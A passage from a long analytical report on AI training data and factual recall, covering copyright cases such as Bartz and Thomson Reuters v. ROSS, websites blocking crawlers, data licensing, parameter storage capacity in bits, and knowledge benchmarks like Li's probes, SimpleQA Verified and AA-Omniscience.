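- Training on the books was fair use, because he found the purpose highly transformative, meaning very different from that of the originals. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic replaced each paper copy it owned with one digital copy and did not distribute it.
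- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic held on to them even after deciding not to train on them.

Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, but as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out, he did not decide whether piracy solely for training could be fair use.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before fees. The settlement does not cover books missing from the agreed list, Anthropic's future conduct or anything Claude writes.

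The legal route, buying and scanning used books, is much cheaper. At an assumed $30 per book, which is probably too low for rare ones, a company could process one copy of each of the 104 million copyrighted books in Google's count for about $3 billion. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than fifteen times that. Finding the books is harder, since most are out of print and many survive only in libraries that won't let a contractor cut them up.

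Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. The decision was narrow, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Chhabria found that these authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama would flood the market for their books, but he added that copying books to train models will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. The case continues over a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

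The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a New York court is handling its case together with several others. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September 2026 to rule that training is fair use. The question was still open in early November.

The first appeals ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to ROSS, a start-up that was building a competing search tool. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that ROSS then obtained question-and-answer memos that others had written from the headnotes, and trained its tool on them. The court held that this was not fair use. ROSS was making a substitute for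 Westlaw, and it could have used the court opinions, which are free.

ROSS's tool only found existing passages, and the court distinguished it from models that write new text. So the ruling doesn't settle the chatbot cases, but part of its reasoning could affect them. The court held that losing the chance to sell headnotes as training data harmed Thomson Reuters. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. Chhabria had called the argument circular because a copyright owner can claim a lost licence fee for any use, so every unlicensed use would harm the market. Alsup also held that authors have no right to a market in training licences.

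Baker Botts suggests that lost licence fees may not count if a judge finds training transformative, but may decide the case otherwise. A company planning a training run in late 2026 has decent legal authority for training on books it has bought but none for keeping pirated ones, and no appeals court has ruled on chatbots either way.

Copyright protects wording and not facts, so a model can still learn many of the facts in a book that a company can't use. If one history of the Mongol Empire is unavailable, the dates are in another. But a fact that only one book contains has no other source, and models already recall such facts least reliably.

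### European rules

The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Copying from pirated libraries does not meet the lawful access condition, so the outcome is similar to that in Bartz.

The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of the content they used in training. Both duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The summary describes sources in general terms and does not list every work, so an author often can't tell whether a particular book was included.

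### Sites that refuse crawlers

Most site owners who opt out do it in robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training sets made from Common Crawl, using archived copies of the sites' files to track changes. In mid-2023, when OpenAI introduced its crawler GPTBot, about 1% of the text in these sets came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. Within a year, the share had risen to 5–7%.

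| What the researchers measured | Date | Share blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text in the three training sets | April 2024 | 5–7% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Text from their largest sites | April 2024 | 20–33% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Text from their largest news sites | April 2024 | nearly 45% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Million most visited websites | September 2025 | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
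| Thousand most visited websites | September 2025 | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | September 2025 | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| News outlets with high factual reporting | September 2025 | 55.4% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |

The 2024 rows count text and the 2025 rows count websites that block GPTBot, so the two groups don't form a trend. In both groups, the larger or more reliable sites block more often. Only 3.7% of outlets that a rating service judged low in factual reporting block GPTBot. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) gives a higher figure for news, about 75%, but it counts publishers that blocked any OpenAI crawler at any time. Fewer than 10% of leading retailers do so. A company that respects requests not to crawl will therefore still collect plenty of product descriptions, but it will collect steadily less good journalism.

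Terms of service restrict more of the text than robots.txt does. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 45% to 55% of the text have terms that place some restriction on crawling or AI use. Most crawlers ignore these terms because software can't easily read a legal page, but a site's owner might be able to enforce them in court.

Blocking a crawler does not delete the copies it has already made. FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of educational web pages, and more than 20% of the text it had gathered before 2024 came from pages that websites later closed to Common Crawl. Anyone who downloaded the collection still has that text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored new web text for educational quality and found no decline, and the share that passed had risen slightly. So far, the blocks threaten a model's knowledge of recent events more than its knowledge of established subjects such as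 chemistry.

The blocks are also getting harder to ignore. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, can refuse a crawler's request. It announced in *Content Independence Day* (Cloudflare, 2025) that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. A year later, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* set out narrower defaults for new customers from 15 September 2026, which would block training crawlers on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers.

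Some crawlers collect pages for both training and search. According to Cloudflare's figures, reproduced in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, 51.8% of crawling is for training, 8.6% for search and 36.6% for mixed purposes. Under Cloudflare's new rules, a customer who blocks training also blocks Google's main crawler, because Cloudflare classifies it as mixed. Customers can opt out of that change, and many probably will, since most sites need to appear in Google's results. Google could then keep collecting pages that its competitors can't.

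### What licences cost

A company can also pay for data. Google licenses Reddit's posts for $60 million a year, according to the blog post *Stages of data gathering for AI training*. This is one of the few publicly known prices. It is small compared with the cost of compute, since one per cent of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion compute budget would pay for eight licences of that size.

The $3,000 a book in the Anthropic settlement compensates authors for past piracy and includes no right to train on their books in future, though it is sometimes treated as a second price. Anthropic approached major publishers about licences in early 2024. According to Alsup's order, it sent an email or two and let the conversations lapse, then bought print copies instead.

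Licensing works best with large owners. C4 contains pages from 15.9 million domains, and no legal department can negotiate with all of them. Cloudflare is trying to automate the process with a marketplace where sites charge crawlers for access, but it is too early to know what the prices will be.

Licensing also divides the supply among companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its competitors', which they attribute to licensing agreements. *The New York Times* licensed its content for AI training in May 2025 while suing OpenAI. If such deals spread, each leading model will have material that the others lack. That makes the forecast less likely, because it requires a single model to hold the knowledge.

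### Whether private data will stay private

Trask and Strahm want private data to reach AI systems, and they explain why it hasn't. Selling data means giving the buyer a copy, and the buyer can then use it for purposes the seller never considered, pass it on or become a competitor. A hospital or bank therefore usually does better by keeping its data. Even the largest technology companies rarely sell the data they collect. On this view, the knowledge inside organisations stays out of general models, and firms with access to it keep an advantage.

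The opposing view is that companies will obtain the data anyway. Users already paste documents into chatbots, and some providers train on those conversations, although business contracts often forbid it. Governments could release the data they own, as the Foundation for American Innovation proposes for US federal data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will become expert in thousands of fields by learning from the data of each. But it places this in the last of three phases, after AI has matched people at AI research and then improved rapidly on its own.

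Trask and Strahm propose a technical solution called attribution-based control. It would let data owners decide which of a model's answers may draw on their data, and let users choose which sources an answer draws on. Each owner would train a separate part of the model, such as one expert in a mixture, or keep the data in a database that the model consults. Secure hardware and encryption would hide the data from everyone else, and the owner could charge for each use. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund the system much as it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

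They say the parts exist and the extra computation is modest, comparable to that of ordinary web encryption. The computation claim is plausible for secure hardware, but calculating directly on encrypted data is still very slow, and nobody has combined all the parts at the scale of a leading model. The volume of data is another difficulty. Trask and Strahm argue that no company can secretly be using 10 to 100 times more data, because it would need 10 to 100 times more compute. By the same reasoning, a million times more data would need a million times more compute, so even with full access a company could train on only a tiny selection.

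Even if the system worked, it wouldn't produce the model in the forecast. The hospital's knowledge would remain in a part that the hospital controls and could withdraw, and most users would never get an answer from that part.

The two views are partly about different kinds of information. Insurance files contain general patterns, such as how an adjuster assesses water damage, and particulars, such as what one family claimed last March. A general model can learn the patterns from a modest number of licensed or anonymised files, and AI companies have good reason to buy them. There are far more particulars, and they change every day. Privacy law and the owners' interests also work against putting them into a model that anyone can query.

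## How many facts a trillion parameters can hold

A company that could collect all the text it wanted would still have to fit the facts into a fixed number of parameters. Researchers measure a model's capacity to store facts in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among n takes log₂ n bits.

By this measure, a founding year takes about 9 bits. Li assumes that someone who knows nothing else about an institution can place its founding between 1500 and 2025. That leaves about 500 possible years, and log₂ 500 is 8.97. Naming the country where a mountain lies takes under 8 bits, because there are only about 200 countries. The 9 bits cover only the year, so a model that could also list the institutions would have to store their names.

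### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996. They invented up to 20 million people, drew each person's details at random, and trained small models on their short biographies. Because the details are random, a model can't infer them from other data and has to store them.

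Random details also make the information easy to count. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities in this experiment, so it takes 16 bits to record, and a university is one of 300, which takes about 8 bits. Birth city, subject of study, employer and pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few more for the name. The city where the person works adds no information, because the employer determines it.

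Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a trained model had stored by looking at the probability it gave to each correct value. For example, picking out a founding year from 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits. A model that has narrowed them to four equally likely years still lacks 2 bits, so it has stored about 7, even though it would name the wrong year three times out of four. They counted only the words that carry a fact, not stock phrases, and divided the total bits by the number of parameters.

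When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The result held for deep and shallow models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and changes to their internal design made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

A stored fact is of little use if the model can only recite the sentence it came from. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Models that had seen each person described in many wordings could answer questions about most of what they had stored. In the researchers' earlier work, models trained on one fixed paragraph per person could recite it but answered almost no questions. This helps explain why the Kimi Team's rewording of encyclopedia text improved recall. Rewording also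 took up little extra space, since models trained on 40 versions of each biography stored nearly as much per parameter.

### A higher estimate from random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. The strings had no grammar or general pattern to learn.

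The team measured how much a model had stored by how well it compressed strings. A model that gives a string a high probability can encode it in fewer bits, and the team counted the bits saved as the amount stored. They added more strings until the total saving stopped rising. It levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter in models that used 16-bit numbers and 3.8 in models that used 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision of each parameter increased capacity by less than a tenth. The paper's overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter.

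The difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits probably comes mostly from the task. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each detail to the right person, and the 2-bit figure doesn't count that learning.

Morris and colleagues also had to repeat their training data many times. Each of their models processed about two billion strings in training, so even with a collection of 8 million strings, a model processed each one about 250 times. That still wasn't enough in the run whose progress they examined in detail, where the model stored only a little over half as much with 8 million strings as it did with smaller collections.

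*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The models' true limit may be higher, since this is what they achieved on the collections tried. The published estimates differ by more than a factor of four, depending on what the models had to store.

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The model takes up eight times as much space if each parameter is stored in two bytes. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates. Its last row comes from an experiment, described below, in which most of the training text was useless.

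| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Founding years at 9 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 400 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 220 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 gigabytes | 110 billion |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes | 90 billion |
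| Biographies, 100 exposures, mixed with junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.05 | 6 gigabytes | 6 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would have room for more than 140 times as much.

### Why a real model stores less

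The largest model in any of these capacity measurements had about 500 million parameters, so applying the results to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of 2,000. But capacity grew in proportion to size across the 500-fold range that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, which makes the extrapolation less risky than it sounds.

The trillion-parameter models are also mixtures of experts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts that used about 9% of its parameters per token. After 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. At that ratio, a trillion parameters would hold about 190 gigabytes instead of 250. After 100 exposures, it stored 1.5 times less. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

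A much bigger loss comes from too few exposures. DeepSeek probably trained V4 Pro on each document about once, so a fact that appears on three web pages got about three exposures. "Washington is the capital of the United States" may appear a million times in a large web archive. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't measure capacity for facts with fewer than 100 exposures, and most recorded facts probably get fewer than that.

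Useless text in the training data reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The useful biographies still got 100 exposures each, but the model stored up to 20 times less of them than it had without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without the junk. Much of the web resembles this junk, such as product serial numbers.

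Companies can reduce this loss. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They suggest that starting each web page with its site's name would do the same, because the model would learn which sites are worth remembering. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm.

Lu and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study, which Li cites, that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise everything in Wikidata, the free database of facts run by the organisation behind Wikipedia.

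This is far less favourable than the bit count suggests. After 100 exposures, a trillion parameters should have room for 110 billion facts the size of a founding year. Wikidata has entries for a little over 100 million people, places and things. Each would need about a thousand such facts to fill the space, and most have far fewer.

Part of the gap arises because the bit count includes partial knowledge, such as narrowing a year down to four candidates, whereas a model has memorised a database only if it gives the right answers. Many facts in Wikidata also take more than 9 bits. A film's director, for example, is another entry in the database, and picking one entry out of 100 million takes up to 27 bits. These two reasons don't seem to explain the whole gap, so the laboratory figures are probably too optimistic even for a clean list of facts.

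Wikidata is only a small part of recorded knowledge, and a general model also needs parameters for grammar, code and reasoning. A company could afford the 100 passes, since running V4 Pro's 33 trillion training tokens through the model 100 times would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But this would cost 100 times as much as a single pass, and after the first few dozen passes the benefit would be almost entirely better recall, with hardly any improvement in predicting new text.

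### Testing recall with real facts

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how much existing models recall. He published a first version in spring 2026 and revised it heavily after outside criticism. The results here come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them with six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the first reference model that answers it correctly, and to tier 7 if none of them does. He dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since they were probably ambiguous. The last column of the table shows how much a tier's score rises when a model has ten times as many parameters.

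| Tier | First reference model to answer | Example of a question | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 points |
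| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 points |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill lies | 2 points |

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its suggestions ended up in the two easiest tiers even when Li asked for harder ones, because a model can only write questions about facts it has learned. For the harder tiers, he took 557 questions from Wikidata and 345 from databases of computer scientists. He wrote or reused the remaining 97 himself. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A model that names only the right field gets half a point.

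He avoided questions that a model could answer by calculation. He also removed 89 that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, mostly because several people or places share a name. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in total parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. On this line, the score is about 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion, and 72% for one with a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

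To check the line, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. But he estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

### Why recall grows with the logarithm of size

A model's capacity grows in direct proportion to its size, but its recall grows only with the logarithm of its size, because obscure facts far outnumber famous ones and appear less often in the training text. A model with ten times the capacity can store many more facts, but these are spread over a much larger pool of obscure ones, so its recall score rises only modestly.

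The exact slope depends largely on how far apart in size Li's reference models are. Each tier contains the questions that one reference model can answer and the one before it can't. The fifth reference model is 2,000 times the size of the first and should be able to answer about four more tiers, each worth a seventh of the score. That works out at 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured.

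*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found the same general pattern in a separate test, where recall of rare facts grew with the logarithm of model size within a single family of models, BLOOM.

Whether a model recalls a fact depends more on how often the training text states it than on how famous its subject is. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, without saying when it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%.

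Models are much more accurate on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. They are least accurate on the founding years of towns and the opening years of bridges. The year a village bridge opened is hard for a model to get right because few pages mention the bridge and fewer give the year.

Letting a model reason before it answers raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning. The gain was largest in the middle tiers and disappeared in tier 7. Reasoning can help a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one.

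### No detectable gain at fixed size

Newer models might store more facts than older ones of the same size. Under the proposed "densing law", a model's capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, scores on Li's test would rise by 1.3 points a month without any increase in model size.

Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. The 95% interval runs from a small decline to a gain of 0.33 points a month. Even at the upper end, a year's gain would be about 4 points, the same as from making the model 1.8 times larger.

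Reasoning improved much faster than recall. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of the same size gained about 2 points a month. The companies that built the models reported these scores, and some of the gain may reflect training aimed at such tests. Even so, a small model released in 2026 can reason much better than one of the same size from 2023, while recalling hardly any more rare facts.

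This matters for the forecast because better training methods don't seem to make up for a lack of parameters in recalling rare facts. Li's explanation is that a problem-solving method can be stored compactly and used many times, whereas each arbitrary date has to be stored separately. The result doesn't show that models have reached their storage limit, because recall could also have stayed flat if companies trained mainly to improve reasoning and code.

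### The argument over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found two serious problems.

One was the scoring. At the time, models lost a point for a wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at obscure questions could score below zero on the hard tiers. Li wrote in the paper that he had kept those negative scores, but his code replaced them with zero. That raised the average score of the smallest models from about −39% to 5% and flattened the line, so that a tenfold increase in size added 15 points instead of 28. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model.

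The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, including a quarter of those about researchers. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. On another, a model was marked wrong if it answered that Dan Suciu works on databases, the subject of his most-cited papers.

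Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan take the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and don't claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size. Their corrected line fits the open-weight models less well than Li's original. But for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, it gives 0.68 trillion, closer than the original's 3.1 trillion.

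Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method couldn't yet give reliable sizes for closed models. His estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rules and on whether he fitted the line to all the open-weight models or only to the mixture-of-experts models.

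In the revised paper, he dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the disputed step in the code makes no difference. He also removed the 89 faulty questions and now gives ranges for closed models. The table compares the three sets of estimates, using the higher-scoring version of each model where Li gives two.

| Model | First version | Sturgeon and Chan | Revised version | 90% interval, revised |
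|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.2 to 2.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2 to 2.5 trillion |

The revised estimates make cautious models look small, because a model that declines to answer now scores the same as one that lacks the fact. The estimate is 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, but Li thinks the newer model's is lower because it refuses more often. Deducting two points for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 without reasoning from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion, and lowers the one for GPT-4.1, which nearly always guesses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

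The estimate of 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o mentioned earlier came from the first version. On the revised line, GPT-4o's score corresponds to about 390 billion, near the top of the range Erdil worked out from price and speed. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion, roughly a third of its widely reported size.

Three of Li's other findings survived all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks:

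- Recall rises with the logarithm of size among open-weight models.
- Recall at a given size has not improved measurably over time. This held when they compared models only with others from the same company or family.
- Total parameters predict recall better than active ones. The difference is smaller than it first looks, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have similar active sizes, which makes active size a poor predictor of anything. Still, a 600 billion-parameter mixture of experts recalls about as much as a dense model of that size. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts store facts almost as well as other parameters.

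### How large a model would need to be for full marks

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on the revised test, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, gaining the remaining 17.4 points would take a model about 12 times as large, or 58 trillion parameters. The usual factor of about three in each direction gives a range of roughly 18 to 190 trillion. A model with 58 trillion parameters would be about 20 times the size of Kimi K3.

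This should not be taken literally, partly because the calculation extends the line about 36-fold beyond the data. Only a few of the models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, and the largest has 1.6 trillion.

The remaining points are also the hardest to gain. GPT-5.5 scored 67% in tier 6, and the best models score 22% to 28% in tier 7. GPT-5.5's overall score of 82.6% implies that it averaged about 97% in the first five tiers, so nearly all of the remaining gain has to come from the last two. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size adds only 8 points in tier 6 and 2 points in tier 7, or 1.4 points to the overall score. At that rate, a perfect score would require a model about a trillion times the size of GPT-5.5.

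That answer is no more believable than 58 trillion. Li expects scores on each tier to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Scores on tier 6 already seem to have reached the steep part. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 16.5% on tier 6 without reasoning, far below GPT-5.5. No model has yet reached the steep part of tier 7, so we can't tell from the available scores how much larger a model would have to be to get there.

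A model could answer all of Li's questions correctly and still fail to recall most of the facts in a large catalogue. The test has as many easy questions as obscure ones, so on Li's line a model with only 42 billion parameters answers half of the questions. A random selection of recorded facts would contain far more from tier 7, and many that are more obscure still.

The answers to all 1,400 questions would fit into a few kilobytes, and a very small model could learn them if its builder repeated them a thousand times in training. The 58 trillion parameters are an estimate of how large a model must be to learn such facts from ordinary training text, where most appear only a few times. A company that repeated rare facts more often could use a smaller model, but recall at a given model size has stayed flat, which suggests that few companies had made much progress with this by mid-2026.

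## What current models know, with and without looking things up

In late 2026, the best model on a broad test of specialist facts answers 68% of the questions correctly without looking anything up. Whether 68% is a high score depends on who chose the questions and how the test scores wrong answers, and the main knowledge tests differ on both.

### SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, in late 2024, when models had nearly mastered the older trivia tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that leading models scored below 50% on it. A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found wrong answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. One question they kept asks for the exact date of birth of the Algerian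 artist Mohammed Racim.

Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. If there are N questions and a model attempts A of them and gets C right,

F1 = 2C / (N + A).

A wrong answer increases A and lowers the score, so refusing is slightly better than making a mistake. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model with a score of 56% should guess when its answer has more than a 28% chance of being right.

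In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6%, and GPT-5 scored 52.3%. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3%, partly because it attempted only about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 54% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5. These figures don't show how many of the questions it skipped it could have answered correctly.

Scores have since risen. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a leaderboard that collects results, listed 74% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original test. Aggregators are weak sources, but this one's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within about a point of those Haas and colleagues measured.

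The test covers mostly general knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, 18% of the questions are about politics, 15% about art and 12% about sport, compared with 16% about science and technology. Haas and colleagues also removed questions that all of the leading models they tried could answer, so a score of 55% is on a deliberately difficult set of questions.

### AA-Omniscience

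*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is meant to test whether models know facts that people need at work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

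The scoring partly reinforces this instruction by adding one point for a correct answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer, and giving zero for a refusal or a partly correct answer. The total ranges from −100 to 100, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. A model that always guesses has a rate near 100%, regardless of how much it knows.

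In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table compares the current results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with earlier ones, including a figure for Gemini 3 Pro Preview from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Some values are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score.

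| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

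Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it has the best net score because it answers only about one question in twenty wrongly, compared with more than one in five for Fable 5.1. A lawyer might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, because a refusal would prompt her to check, unlike a confident mistake.

The best recall accuracy also rose, from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first, and then to 68% on the harder version. Much of this improvement may come from larger models. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among open-weight models, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 had led on accuracy because of its 3 trillion parameters, a figure that comes from Musk. Hallucination rates didn't fall consistently as models grew, so training a model to recognise what it doesn't know seems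 to be a separate task from storing more facts.

No model led in every field in the first results. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. That counts against the idea of one comprehensive model.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that under this scoring, a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, which may favour OpenAI's models. There is no score for human specialists, so nobody knows how a good lawyer would do on the legal questions.

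### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its main score is the share of correct answers, so wrong answers and refusals lower it equally.

HLE is less useful for measuring recall because a model can work out many of the answers. Artificial Analysis now also runs HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. A single score for either exam can't show whether a model improved because it knew more or because it reasoned better. HLE is therefore relevant mainly to the expert reading of "comprehensive".

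### Rare facts, other languages and recent events

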